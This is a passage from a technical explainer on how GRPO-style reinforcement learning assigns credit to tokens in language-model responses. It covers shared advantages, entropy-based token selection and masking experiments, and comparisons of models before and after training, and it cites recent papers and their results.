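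Real text also has fewer open choices than the example. *ProAS* (2026), a paper on training agents, notes that the tokens of a response share a multiplier but can have different gradients. When the model is almost sure of the next token, that token's gradient is usually close to zero, so it adds little noise.

*ForkGRPO* (2026) roughly estimates how often a shared score has the wrong sign for part of a response. It used diffusion language models, which fill in text in several places at once instead of strictly from left to right. The researchers generated several continuations from intermediate points to estimate how each segment changed the chance of success. About 1% to 5% of the segments in successful responses lowered that chance but would have received positive credit. Segments that raised it in failed responses were more common. These estimates come from a limited number of continuations,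 and the proportions may differ in ordinary language models.

### Responses that begin the same way

A group of responses to one prompt already does some of the averaging within a single update. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that GRPO's gradient is a U-statistic, a classical kind of estimate that averages over combinations of samples. Here the combinations are pairs. Write gᵢ for the sum of the token gradients in response i, which is the direction that makes the whole response more likely. Before the division by the standard deviation, and with a plain sum over tokens, GRPO's update is proportional to the average over all pairs of

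(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)(gᵢ − gⱼ)

A pair of responses with the same reward contributes nothing. If one passes and the other fails, any opening they share appears in both gᵢ and gⱼ and cancels, leaving only the tokens after they diverge.

A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of a response, while GRPO normally starts from one score for the outcome. In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that GRPO's objective stays exactly the same if we replace each token's advantage with the average over all the responses in the group whose openings are identical up to and including that token.

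Their example has six responses, with letters standing for tokens. Response 3 is JKLM and earns 1. Responses 4 and 5 both begin with JKLNQ and earn 0. The other three begin differently and earn 0.5 each, so the group's average reward is 0.42.

| Tokens | Responses that contain them | Their average reward | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| JKL | 3, 4 and 5 | 0.33 | −0.22 |
| M | 3 | 1 | +1.55 |
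| NQ | 4 and 5 | 0 | −1.11 |

GRPO gives the token J a weight of +1.55 in response 3 and −1.11 in each of responses 4 and 5. The context is the same in all three, so the gradients are identical and their weights add up to −0.66, or three times −0.22. The effect is the same as if a process reward model had given the opening JKL a score of 0.33, the average reward of the responses that begin with it. This score is an estimate of Q for the opening from three samples. The theorem is a version of the proof above for a finite group, and the estimates it describes can be very rough.

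The theorem assumes that the algorithm averages over all the tokens in the group, as DAPO does. Dividing by each response's length instead would give the copies of J different weights. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm makes only one update per batch, so that clipping has no effect.

To find out how often openings overlap in practice, Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Only 12 of 6,700 groups of six responses had no overlap, and all 1,100 groups of 36 had some. But these counts don't show that the responses shared much, since two responses count as overlapping even if they share only their first word. The proportion of tokens in shared openings rose sharply during training, as the model's responses became more alike. Once a response has diverged from all the others, its remaining tokens get only that response's score. Two responses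 that state the same plan in different words don't count as sharing it.

Sullivan and Koller regard part of this mechanism as a flaw. In their example, the best response in the group begins with JKL, but the update makes JKL less likely, and the effect is tripled because three responses contain it. Their correction, λ-GRPO, divides each token's term by the number of responses that share it. They tested it on two small models and five mathematics benchmarks, with and without a KL penalty. The table gives average accuracy.

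| Model | KL strength β | Before training | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 0 | 51.7% | 48.4% | 55.8% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.04 | 51.7% | 53.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0 | 8.1% | 8.4% | 10.0% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.04 | 8.1% | 10.0% | 9.7% |

λ-GRPO did better than GRPO in 15 of the 20 individual comparisons. All four λ-GRPO models also reached a higher peak on validation problems than their GRPO counterparts, on average in less than half as many steps. However, the largest improvement was over a GRPO run that had made the model worse, and for the Qwen models the margins of error on one benchmark were about nine percentage points. Sullivan and Koller themselves note that they used only small models and one training set.

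The correction probably doesn't fix an error in credit assignment. The proof requires the sum to reflect the model's own probabilities, and it does so because each opening is counted once for every response that contains it. In the example, JKL led to a below-average reward, so making it less likely was reasonable on that evidence, while M got a large positive weight. λ-GRPO gives up the correct average, but it may still help by keeping the model from settling too quickly on common openings, which is one of the benefits Sullivan and Koller claim for it.

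### Is it only supervised learning?

Samineni and colleagues are much more critical of the shared score and regard GRPO as little more than weighted supervised learning. They argue that describing text generation as a series of decisions adds little when the state is just a record of the earlier tokens and the algorithm splits the reward evenly across the sequence. In their view, no token's update takes into account the returns expected from that point on.

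They trained Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target. They sampled five responses per problem. Besides GRPO with and without a KL penalty, they tested three kinds of supervised training on the model's own latest responses. One raised the probability of correct responses, another lowered the probability of wrong ones, and the third did both with equal, constant weights.

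On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 0.6% to about 65% for the smaller model and from 22.7% to about 85% for the larger one, with little difference between methods. On Countdown, it rose from 4.5% to about 45% and from 9.7% to about 70%. Results varied more on Countdown, but training on both correct and wrong responses, or only on correct ones, stayed close to GRPO. Training only on wrong responses did about as well as the other methods on GSM8K but much worse on Countdown. Samineni and colleagues used only two random seeds, so they could easily have missed small differences between the methods.

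The proof would lead us to expect these results, because Samineni and colleagues drew fresh responses from the current model throughout training. With fresh responses, raising the log-probability of the correct ones is essentially REINFORCE with a 0/1 reward and no baseline, and also lowering that of the wrong ones is similar to adding a baseline. The methods they compared were therefore closely related. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) likewise describes policy-gradient training as learning from the model's own responses after a checker has reweighted them.

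"Weighted supervised learning" is a fair description of the calculation, but it doesn't imply that all tokens learn the same thing. The weights on a token average out to its advantage because the responses come from the model itself. With a fixed set of texts by other writers, the weights don't average out this way, and training pulls even an irrelevant phrase towards its frequency in those texts. The shared score also accounts for future returns. When the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, the return from any token onwards is the final reward, and each response provides one noisy sample of it.

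Samineni and colleagues also blame the even split for the growing length of responses during training, but their derivation depends on GRPO's division by response length too. In their GRPO runs, responses first got shorter and later longer. On Countdown, the larger model's wrong responses got longer while its correct ones stayed about the same length. But none of the five methods they compared was GRPO without the length division, so the experiment can't show that the shared advantage alone is responsible. There were also fewer wrong responses as training went on, and those that remained may have come from harder problems.

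### Does a shared advantage restrict the update?

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, calls the shared advantage a "fundamental credit assignment failure". This description fits any single response, because the decisive step gets the same advantage as the filler. But the paper also derives the standard result that the reward minus the value of the current state equals the token's advantage in expectation, and it shows that subtracting a baseline adds no bias. Sharing the advantage therefore makes the updates noisier without changing their average direction.

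They also argue that GRPO is exact for a single response but increasingly biased for agents that receive rewards over several turns. The algorithm counts rewards that the agent has already received, and it subtracts the value of the initial prompt instead of the value of the current state. Both errors make the advantage estimate wrong, but they are determined before the agent chooses its next action, so by the paper's own argument about baselines they don't change the average gradient. They do add noise, which could be serious over many turns.

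The paper's experiment concerns the number of directions in which the responses push the parameters. Mishra and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with groups of 2, 4 and 8 responses, using three random seeds for each. Every 50 steps, they put each response's gradient for a given layer into one row of a matrix and computed the matrix's effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions that account for most of it:

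effective rank = (Σᵢ σᵢ)² / Σᵢ σᵢ²

The σᵢ are the matrix's singular values, which measure its size in each direction. A matrix with two equally strong directions has an effective rank of 2, and a matrix with a single dominant direction has one close to 1. The effective rank was about 2 for all three group sizes. Mishra and colleagues conclude that extra responses refine the same two directions without adding new ones.

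It's unclear whether the shared advantage causes this. For a group of two, 2 is the highest rank possible, so that result shows no loss. For a group of eight, the rank could be low because responses to the same question resemble each other, which the paper suggests as part of the explanation. The experiment didn't include a comparison with token-level advantages, which would have helped. Larger groups also learned faster despite the similar rank.

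### Where GRPO departs from the proof

With rewards of 0 and 1, dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts, but not the direction of its average update. The direction stays the same because the average direction of passing responses is exactly opposite to that of failing ones. In large groups, training then maximises the sum of 2 arcsin √p over the prompts, where p is the pass rate, instead of the sum of p. With graded rewards and small groups, the direction can change too, because the divisor depends on each response's own reward.

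*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related distortion. In groups with both passing and failing responses, GRPO underestimates advantages on hard prompts and overestimates them on easy ones. For a prompt with a 10% pass rate and groups of eight, the baseline in these mixed groups averages about 0.18 instead of 0.10, so a correct response gets too little credit. Groups in which every response passes or every response fails contribute nothing to the update, so with 0/1 rewards this bias again affects the prompt's weight but not the direction of its average update.

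Length normalisation divides each token's weight by the length of its response, so tokens in shorter responses count more. Suppose a correct response of 500 tokens and a wrong one of 5,000 share an opening and have advantages of +1 and −1. Without normalisation, the weights on the opening cancel. With it, they are +0.002 and −0.0002, so the opening becomes more likely only because the correct response was shorter. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows more generally that unequal weighting within a group causes systematic biases on shared openings.

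Clipping also interferes with the averaging. Once a token's probability has risen past the upper limit, clipping removes its positive weights but keeps its negative ones. The weights on an irrelevant token in a shared opening then no longer cancel, and the update pushes its probability back down. This bias limits how much noise can change a token's probability within one batch, but it also limits tokens whose probability should rise a lot.

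Stale samples, which were generated by an earlier version of the model, cause a different problem. An exact correction would multiply each response's weight by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, which is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. As *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) explains, this product makes training extremely noisy. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the product is about 21,000 if each token has become 1% more likely and about 0.00004 if each has become 1% less likely.

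PPO and GRPO use only the token's own ratio. This doesn't account for how the current model may reach the same context more or less often than the old one did, or may continue differently afterwards. In *TIC-GRPO*, Pang, Luo and Jin (2025) find that GRPO in effect estimates the gradient for the old model. They consider the resulting bias negligible in practice because training replaces the old model every few steps. The approximation should get worse as developers make more updates from each batch.

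The average gradient is still valid when tokens share parameters, but its effect on a single token is harder to interpret. In the 1,000-choice example, each choice had its own parameter, which didn't change on average if the choice had zero advantage. In a language model, an update to one token also changes the probabilities of others, including the same word in other contexts. This can be useful because two responses that express the same plan in different words can both reinforce it. The optimiser also affects how much each parameter changes. AdamW, which is normally used, divides each parameter's step by a measure of its recent gradient size. In the example, this would enlarge the steps for the irrelevant choices relative to the decisive one, since their totals after 100 responses are about ten times smaller.

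Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found a harmful case of this interaction. During GRPO training, the probability of correct responses sometimes rose only slightly or even fell. They attribute this to penalties on tokens in wrong responses. When the model represents such a token much like one in a correct response, making the first less likely can also make the second less likely. Their analysis covers only the network's last layer and treats training as a continuous process, so it explains how a penalty can spread but doesn't predict how far it spreads in a full model.

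## Why does a minority of tokens carry most of the learning?

At most positions in a response, a language model gives nearly all the probability to one token, and the update for that token is usually close to zero whatever reward the response received. The shared reward therefore has most of its direct effect at the minority of positions where several tokens were plausible. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, training on only the tokens at these uncertain positions often worked about as well as training on all tokens, and sometimes better. But training on a random sample of tokens also worked nearly as well as training on all of them, so uncertainty may not fully explain the result.

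### How certainty shrinks an update

The last layer of a language model gives each token v in the vocabulary a number z_v, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π_v = exp(z_v) / Σₖ exp(z_k)

If the model draws token a, the logarithm of its probability is

log π_a = z_a − log Σₖ exp(z_k)

Raising z_a slightly increases the first term at a rate of 1 and the second at a rate of π_a. Raising any other logit z_v affects only the second term, at a rate of π_v. After multiplying by the advantage A, the updates are

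- for the sampled token: A (1 − π_a)
- for every other token: −A π_v

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive this rule for GRPO in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, assuming the model has barely changed since it wrote the response.

In the sentence that began "I will sort the", "list" had a probability of 0.7, "numbers" 0.2 and all other tokens 0.1 combined. If the model writes "list" in a response with an advantage of −0.75, the update lowers the logit of "list" by 0.225 and raises the logit of "numbers" by 0.15 and those of the remaining tokens by a total of 0.075 (all times the learning rate). If the probability of "list" had been 0.99, its logit would have fallen by only 0.0075.

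The factor 1 − π also limits a token's effect on the rest of the network. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild assumptions about the layers, the size of a token's gradient at any layer lies between two bounds proportional to 1 − π. The researchers also measured the gradient over all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model and found that its size was roughly proportional to 1 − π.

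To compare positions instead of single tokens, we can average over the tokens the model might draw. With an advantage of 1, the squared length of the logit update after drawing a is

(1 − π_a)² + Σ_{v≠a} π_v² = 1 − 2π_a + Σᵥ π_v²

The model draws a with probability π_a, so the expected value is 1 − Σᵥ π_v². This is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability, and close to 1 when many tokens share it.

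Token entropy is the more common measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σᵥ π_v log π_v

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 1.

| Position | Entropy in bits | Expected squared size of the update |
|---|---|---|
| Two tokens, 99% and 1% | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Two tokens, 80% and 20% | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Two tokens, 50% each | 1 | 0.50 |
| Four tokens, 25% each | 2 | 0.75 |

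Much of an update can be noise, as at the choice between "I will" and "Let me", so a large one doesn't necessarily teach the model anything. The useful part is the average update, which for the logit of token a comes to π_a A(s, a), its probability times its true advantage. For two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, whose average final rewards differ by d, this is

p (1 − p) d

For the same difference in reward d, an even choice gives 0.25d and a 99-to-1 choice gives 0.0099d, so the logit moves about 25 times faster at the even choice. A model that takes a bad step 99% of the time learns slowly to avoid it, mainly because it rarely samples the alternative.

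Confident positions usually produce almost no update, but they produce a very large one when the model draws a rare token. In the 99-to-1 case, drawing the common token gives an update with a squared length of 0.0002, while drawing the rare one gives 1.96, which is more than any draw at an even fork gives. The rare draws account for 99% of the expected squared length of 0.02.

According to *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026), rewarding a rare token can also make other rare tokens at that position more likely. Suppose one token has a probability of 97% and three others have 1% each. The model draws one of the three, the advantage is +1, and the learning rate is 0.1. If we apply the update directly to the logits, the common token loses probability to all three rare ones. The drawn token rises to 1.21% and the other two rise to 1.10% each.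 A penalty, with an advantage of −1, instead raises the common token to 97.4% and lowers all three rare ones, so the model becomes even more certain.

Entropy describes a position, while 1 − π depends on the token drawn there, but the two usually rise together. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model from Alibaba, the median probability of the sampled token fell steadily as entropy rose. Entropy and probability were also inversely correlated within individual questions, in both this model and the 3-billion-parameter version.

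### How much a token can reveal about the outcome

Entropy also limits how strongly the choice of token can be related to the final score. He et al. consider how the probabilities at a position would change if we already knew the outcome. In the earlier example with two opening plans, the model chose to sort first 80% of the time, and 85% of those responses passed, compared with 75% overall. By Bayes' rule, 91% of the responses that passed had sorted first (0.8 × 0.85 / 0.75), compared with 48% of those that failed.

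The average size of this shift, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the mutual information between the token and the reward. Here it is about 0.14 bits. It can never exceed the token's entropy, because it equals the uncertainty about the token before we know the reward R minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(yₜ; R | sₜ) = H(yₜ | sₜ) − H(yₜ | sₜ, R) ≤ H(yₜ | sₜ)

The inequality holds because H(yₜ | sₜ, R) can't be negative. The plan has an entropy of 0.72 bits, well above the information it gives about the outcome. At a 99-to-1 position, the choice of token can reveal at most 0.08 bits about the outcome on average.

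As He and colleagues stress, the bound means that low entropy rules out a large average shift, not that high entropy implies one. For example, the choice between "I will" and "Let me" can have up to 1 bit of entropy even though it doesn't help predict the result.

The bound also concerns the average over draws, so a single rare token can still be very informative. Suppose a correct index has a probability of 99% and leads to a pass 90% of the time, while a faulty one has a probability of 1% and always fails. The token at this position gives only about 0.03 bits of information about the outcome on average. But drawing the faulty index raises the probability of failure from 10.9% to 100%, making it about nine times as likely. The same exception applies to the gradient, and it covers mistakes like the one that ruined the median function.

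A second limit applies to the response as a whole. The chain rule for mutual information adds up what each token reveals beyond the tokens before it:

Σₜ I(yₜ; R | x, y₍<t₎) = I(y; R | x) ≤ H(R | x) ≤ 1 bit

Each term is an average over the texts that could precede the token. Together, all the tokens in a response can provide at most one bit of information about a right-or-wrong reward, however long the response is. With a pass rate of 75%, the limit falls to 0.81 bits. If one early decision settles the outcome, the thousands of tokens after it add almost no information about the reward.

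### Which tokens are uncertain?

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured entropy in more than a million tokens that the reasoning model Qwen3-8B wrote while answering AIME 2024 and 2025 problems. They used natural logarithms, so their values are about 0.69 times those in bits. Of these tokens, 50.64% had an entropy below 0.01, equivalent to a two-way choice in which one token has a probability of nearly 99.9%. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, about that of a 60-to-40 choice.

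For a rough estimate, we can treat the most uncertain fifth of tokens as 60-to-40 choices, the most confident half as 99.87-to-0.13 choices, and the rest as 95-to-5 choices (the last split is a guess). Using 1 − Σ π_v², the uncertain fifth would then account for about three-quarters of the total expected squared size of the updates.

Wang and colleagues then compared the tokens with the highest and lowest average entropy, counting only those that appeared more than 100 times. The high-entropy tokens often connected two steps of reasoning ("wait", "however", "unless", "thus", "because") or introduced an assumption ("suppose", "assume", "define"). The low-entropy tokens were often word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. They call high-entropy tokens forking tokens, since the reasoning can branch there. The label applies to a token at a particular position, so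 the same word can be a forking token in one sentence and almost certain in another.

They tested whether these positions matter for reasoning by varying the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, and one below 1 concentrates them on the most likely tokens. They set one temperature for the forks, the positions with entropy above 0.672, and another for the rest. Lowering the temperature at the forks reduced accuracy on AIME much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it moderately at the forks improved accuracy, but raising it elsewhere could make the model write nonsense. This supports treating the two groups differently when generating text, although it doesn't show which tokens the model learns from.

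Reinforcement learning mostly left the forks where they were. Wang and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with DAPO and had the trained model answer problems from six benchmarks. They then ran earlier versions of the model over the same responses and compared which fifth of the positions each version was most uncertain about. After 1,360 training steps, 86.67% of these positions were the same as for the base model, whereas two unrelated selections would overlap by about 20%. During training, entropy barely changed at confident positions and changed more at uncertain ones, as the p(1 − p) factor would suggest.

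These figures also show how loose the information bound is. In a response of 10,000 tokens with the same entropy distribution, the 2,000 highest-entropy tokens have a combined limit of more than 1,900 bits, but the outcome contains at most one bit. Most forks must therefore carry very little information about whether the answer will be right. Even the lowest-entropy half of the tokens has a combined limit of up to 73 bits, so the bound alone doesn't prove that the outcome depends on the forks.

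### Training on one token in five

Wang and colleagues tested the idea by training only on the most uncertain 20% of tokens in each batch. They multiplied the other tokens' terms in the DAPO objective by zero, but kept those tokens in the responses and still scored each response by its final answer. They used the same 17,000 mathematics problems and 20,480-token length limit as when training on all tokens. The table shows accuracy averaged over 16 responses per problem.

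| Base model | Benchmark | All tokens | Top 20% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 55.8% | 63.5% | +7.7 |
| | AIME 2025 | 45.6% | 56.7% | +11.0 |
| | Average of six | 66.6% | 70.7% | +4.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | 45.2% | 50.4% | +5.2 |
| | AIME 2025 | 38.1% | 42.9% | +4.8 |
| | Average of six | 61.4% | 64.4% | +3.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 33.3% | 34.6% | +1.3 |
| | AIME 2025 | 25.4% | 26.3% | +0.8 |
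| | Average of six | 53.7% | 54.2% | +0.5 |

The gain grew with model size and was concentrated on the hardest problems. The 32-billion-parameter model improved by only half a point on MATH500 and 0.1 on Minerva, two of the other benchmarks. Each AIME has 30 problems, so a gain of 11 points is a little over three problems. Averaging over 16 responses reduces the effect of luck on the score, but it doesn't show how much the score would change if the model were trained again.

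Wang and colleagues also varied the share of tokens used for training. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the top 10%, 20% and 50% gave similar results, but training on only the bottom 80% gave much worse results, even though it used four times as many tokens as the top 20%. For the two larger models, accuracy was slightly lower with the top 10% than with the top 20%, and considerably lower with all the tokens.

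They attribute the result to exploration. With the top 20% of tokens, the model's overall entropy stayed higher for most of training than with 10%, 50% or 100%, so the model kept trying different lines of reasoning. They suggest that the smallest model lacked the capacity to benefit. Exploration would explain why leaving out confident tokens can improve the results. If those tokens only added a little noise, removing them should make little difference.

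Some of the gain from training on the top 20% of tokens may have come from longer reasoning. Responses were on average 24% longer for the largest model, 61% longer for the middle one and 37% longer for the smallest. When Wang and colleagues raised the length limit to 29,696 tokens and continued training the largest model, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 63.5% to 68.1%. But longer responses alone aren't enough to raise accuracy much, since the smallest model gained only half a point.

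Wang and colleagues also ran tests outside mathematics and on a model other than Qwen. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the 32-billion-parameter model did better after training on the top 10% or 20% of tokens than on all of them, even though it was trained only on mathematics. The results fluctuated so much during training that they smoothed the curves before comparing them.

The test on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave much weaker evidence. The base model solved only about 1% of the training problems and often repeated words, so the researchers first trained it on 10,000 correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B. In the reinforcement learning afterward, training on the top 20% of tokens again did better than training on all of them, but both scores on AIME 2024 were low, and Wang and colleagues find this result less convincing. They also caution that other settings may need a different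 percentage.

### Rewards and penalties at confident and uncertain positions

Wang and colleagues trained on correct and wrong responses together. A study by He and colleagues separated them and divided the tokens into four groups, according to whether the token was uncertain or confident and whether its response was correct or wrong. They counted a token as uncertain if its entropy was above the average for the responses to that problem, which was true of roughly a quarter of tokens. In each experiment, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only one group for 120 steps, with eight responses per problem, and averaged the results of two runs.

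They evaluated the models on AIME 2024 by average accuracy and pass@32. Average accuracy is the share of 32 attempts that are correct. Pass@32 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 32 attempts, so it falls if the model keeps repeating the same few approaches.

| Trained on | What happened |
|---|---|
| Uncertain tokens in correct responses | Accuracy and Pass@32 both kept improving |
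| Confident tokens in correct responses | Early gains, then entropy collapsed. Reaching the accuracy of the group above took 5.5 times as many steps, and Pass@32 was 12% lower |
| Uncertain tokens in wrong responses | Entropy stayed higher. Training converged about 1.5 times as fast as for the group below, with better accuracy |
| Confident tokens in wrong responses | Entropy stayed higher and results improved, but less |

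A token's uncertainty mattered much more for rewards than for penalties. When He and colleagues rewarded only confident tokens, the model concentrated on answers it already favoured. Given enough attempts per problem, up to 256, the untrained model solved more AIME problems than this trained one. When they instead penalised only uncertain tokens in wrong responses, the model did nearly as well as the full GRPO version at large numbers of attempts.

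The softmax gradient helps explain the effect of penalties. A penalty on an uncertain token raises the logits of the alternatives in proportion to their probabilities, so most of the increase goes to alternatives that were already fairly probable. A penalty on a confident token usually has little effect, and the token may well be correct. One example, from He and colleagues, is routine mathematical notation, which appears in both right and wrong answers.

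The experiment is good evidence that uncertain tokens have a greater effect per token, because training on them gave better results even though they were the smaller group. Confident tokens were also useful, since rewarding them improved the model early in training and penalising them helped too. However, the differences on a 30-problem test come from only two runs per group.

He and colleagues used these results to design hindsight-aware policy optimisation (HAPO), which keeps all the tokens but changes their advantages according to entropy. For a token with entropy H, it first computes how far H lies from the group's mean μ in standard deviations σ, with limits that depend on the advantage:

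C = clip( (H − μ) / σ, −|A| / φ, |A| / φ )

A_new = A + α · sign(A) · C

Uncertain tokens get a larger reward or penalty, and confident tokens get a smaller one. With α = 0.2 and φ = 2, no token's advantage changes by more than 10%, which is far milder than excluding 80% of the tokens from the update.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HAPO averaged 48.6% over six mathematics benchmarks, against 47.2% for DAPO and 47.9% for training on the top 20%. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HAPO scored 57.0%, DAPO 55.1% and training on the top 20% 53.7%. Training on the top 20% did slightly better than DAPO on the larger model and worse on the smaller one, which fits the pattern Wang and colleagues found.

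HAPO's largest gain over DAPO on the 7-billion-parameter model was 4.1 points on AIME 2024, where it scored 39.8%. Changing α from 0.2 to 0.3 reduced that score to 35.7%, the same as DAPO's, while the average over all benchmarks fell by only 1.3 points. A gain that disappears after such a small change may be partly luck. He and colleagues also switched off the adjustment for one group of tokens at a time. The average fell by 1.2 to 1.4 points when they switched it off for uncertain tokens and by 0.5 to 0.9 points when they did so for confident ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small.

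### What does masking tokens show?

Masking some tokens, which means setting their updates to zero, shows whether the remaining tokens are enough to train the model. Even if they are, the masked tokens may also have been useful for training, because different tokens can provide much the same information.

Training on a random subset of tokens is the natural control. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the Qwen3-8B base model on a random 20% of tokens, and it reached 42.6% accuracy, compared with 43.6% when trained on all tokens. They also trained on only high-entropy tokens in a second set of experiments, which used different data and a different number of steps.

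| Trained on | AIME | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 5.8% | 34.2% | 25.7% | 71.8% | 34.4% |
| Random 20% | 8.1% | 32.8% | 22.9% | 70.9% | 33.7% |
| High-entropy tokens | 1.8% | 33.7% | 27.5% | 74.4% | 34.4% |

The differences between the averages are within the variation across repeated runs. A random fifth of all tokens contains only about a fifth of the uncertain ones, yet training on it almost matched training on all tokens. So matching full training with 20% of tokens isn't by itself evidence that the chosen 20% were special.

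In *Not All Tokens Are Needed*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) masked tokens at random, keeping each with a probability of 50% and doubling the updates of those they kept. This matched ordinary GRPO over five runs with Qwen3-8B because each token's expected update stays the same, although it is noisier. A random mask drops a given fork in some responses but keeps it in others, whereas training on the bottom 80% leaves out the most uncertain positions every time. The poor result for the bottom 80% is therefore better evidence for the importance of forks than the good result for the top 20%. Redundancy alone also doesn't easily explain why training on the top 20% beat full training in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. But the random masks were tested on a smaller model, where Wang and colleagues had also found almost no gain from the top 20%.

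An entropy mask chooses which positions to keep based only on the context, not on which token the model sampled there, so the proof about average updates still holds at the positions it keeps. If we instead dropped only the unlikely tokens, the updates at a position might no longer cancel. Suppose responses that continue from a certain context pass more often than usual for the prompt. The common token there would get mostly positive weights, with no updates from the rare token to offset them, so it would become more likely even if both tokens were equally good.

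Masking a token removes its contribution to the training signal, but its probability can still change because all tokens share the model's parameters. Yang and colleagues showed this on logic puzzles by updating a 7-billion-parameter model with only the tokens whose probability was below 0.25. The resulting changes closely resembled those from a full update. Tokens with a probability above 0.75 changed more in this experiment, where they were masked, than when the researchers trained only on them. In a full update, fewer than half of the high-probability tokens with positive advantages became more likely.

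Yang and colleagues concluded that unlikely tokens have too much influence and gave them less weight. This improved a 3-billion-parameter model's performance on the puzzles by 35.9% relative to GRPO, which seems to contradict the advice to train on uncertain tokens. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) attributes the disagreement to the number of updates each team made from one batch of responses. Yang and colleagues made two, while Wang and colleagues made 16. With each update, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one spreads out in proportion to one minus the token's probability. The spread is nine times as wide for a token with a probability of 0.1 as for one with 0.9, so unlikely tokens reach the clipping limits much sooner.

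Measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model support this account. When the model had changed little since generating the responses, unlikely tokens produced much larger gradients than likely ones. After more updates, clipping removed most of the unlikely tokens' contribution, and likely tokens dominated. The 1 − π rule describes the update before clipping, so the share of learning from uncertain tokens depends on both the text and how often the developer reuses each batch.

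## Is entropy the right way to find the tokens that matter?

Entropy is only a partial guide to which tokens matter. It measures how uncertain the model is at a position, but training doesn't necessarily change the model's predictions there, and a changed prediction doesn't necessarily affect the answer. Researchers have compared models before and after reinforcement learning, and swapped tokens between them, to find out where training has an effect. They found that most predictions hardly change and the few large changes account for most of the gain in accuracy. Many of these large changes are at uncertain positions, but some overturn predictions the original model was confident in.

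### Where does training change the model?

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning, one with DAPO and the other with SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe that restricts updates more tightly. Each trained model answered every AIME 2024 problem 32 times. At each position in these responses, the researchers gave the base model the same preceding text and compared its probabilities for the next token with the trained model's.

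They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the base model's distribution, Q the trained model's and M the average of the two, it is

JS = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

The divergence is 0 when both models give every token the same probability, and ln 2, about 0.69, when no token is possible under both. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it is the same in both directions and never infinite. If the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%, changing them to 50% each produces a divergence of 0.05, and swapping them produces 0.19. Meng and colleagues count values above 0.1 as high.

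The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. Changes were also sparse on AIME 2025, on GPQA-Diamond's graduate-level science questions, and in Mistral-Small-24B, so the pattern is not specific to Qwen models or math problems.

The exact percentages depend on how Meng and colleagues sampled. They kept only the most likely tokens that together held 70% of the probability, both when sampling and when comparing the models. If the same token has more than 70% of the probability in both models, it is the only one left and the divergence is zero, even if training raised its probability from 75% to 95%. But most positions still had a divergence near zero when they repeated the comparison with estimates of the full distributions.

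The average divergence was highest at the start of a response, fell in the middle and rose slightly near the end. Meng and colleagues link the early changes to the choice of approach and the late ones to formatting the answer and stopping. But individual responses had large changes scattered throughout. The word itself was also a poor guide to where the models diverged. "The" was one of the most common tokens at high-divergence positions, but the two models almost agreed in the great majority of places where it appeared.

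Supervised fine-tuning changed the predictions at many more positions. The researchers trained the same base model on 42,000 examples from a dataset distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the trained model's predictions differed from the original's throughout the response. The parameters also changed more. The researchers measured this by adding up the absolute changes in all the parameters and dividing by the sum of the parameters' absolute values before and after training. With the same amount of data and number of steps, the ratio for Qwen2.5-32B was 0.0014 after reinforcement learning and 0.0035 after supervised fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the ratios were 0.0014 and 0.0094.

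This contrast may come from the source of the training responses rather than from the reward. The supervised examples came from another model, whereas reinforcement learning uses the model's own responses, which already fit its predictions. Supervised training on the model's own correct responses would separate the two explanations. In experiments by Samineni and colleagues, this kind of training performed about as well as GRPO.

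### Can training overturn a confident prediction?

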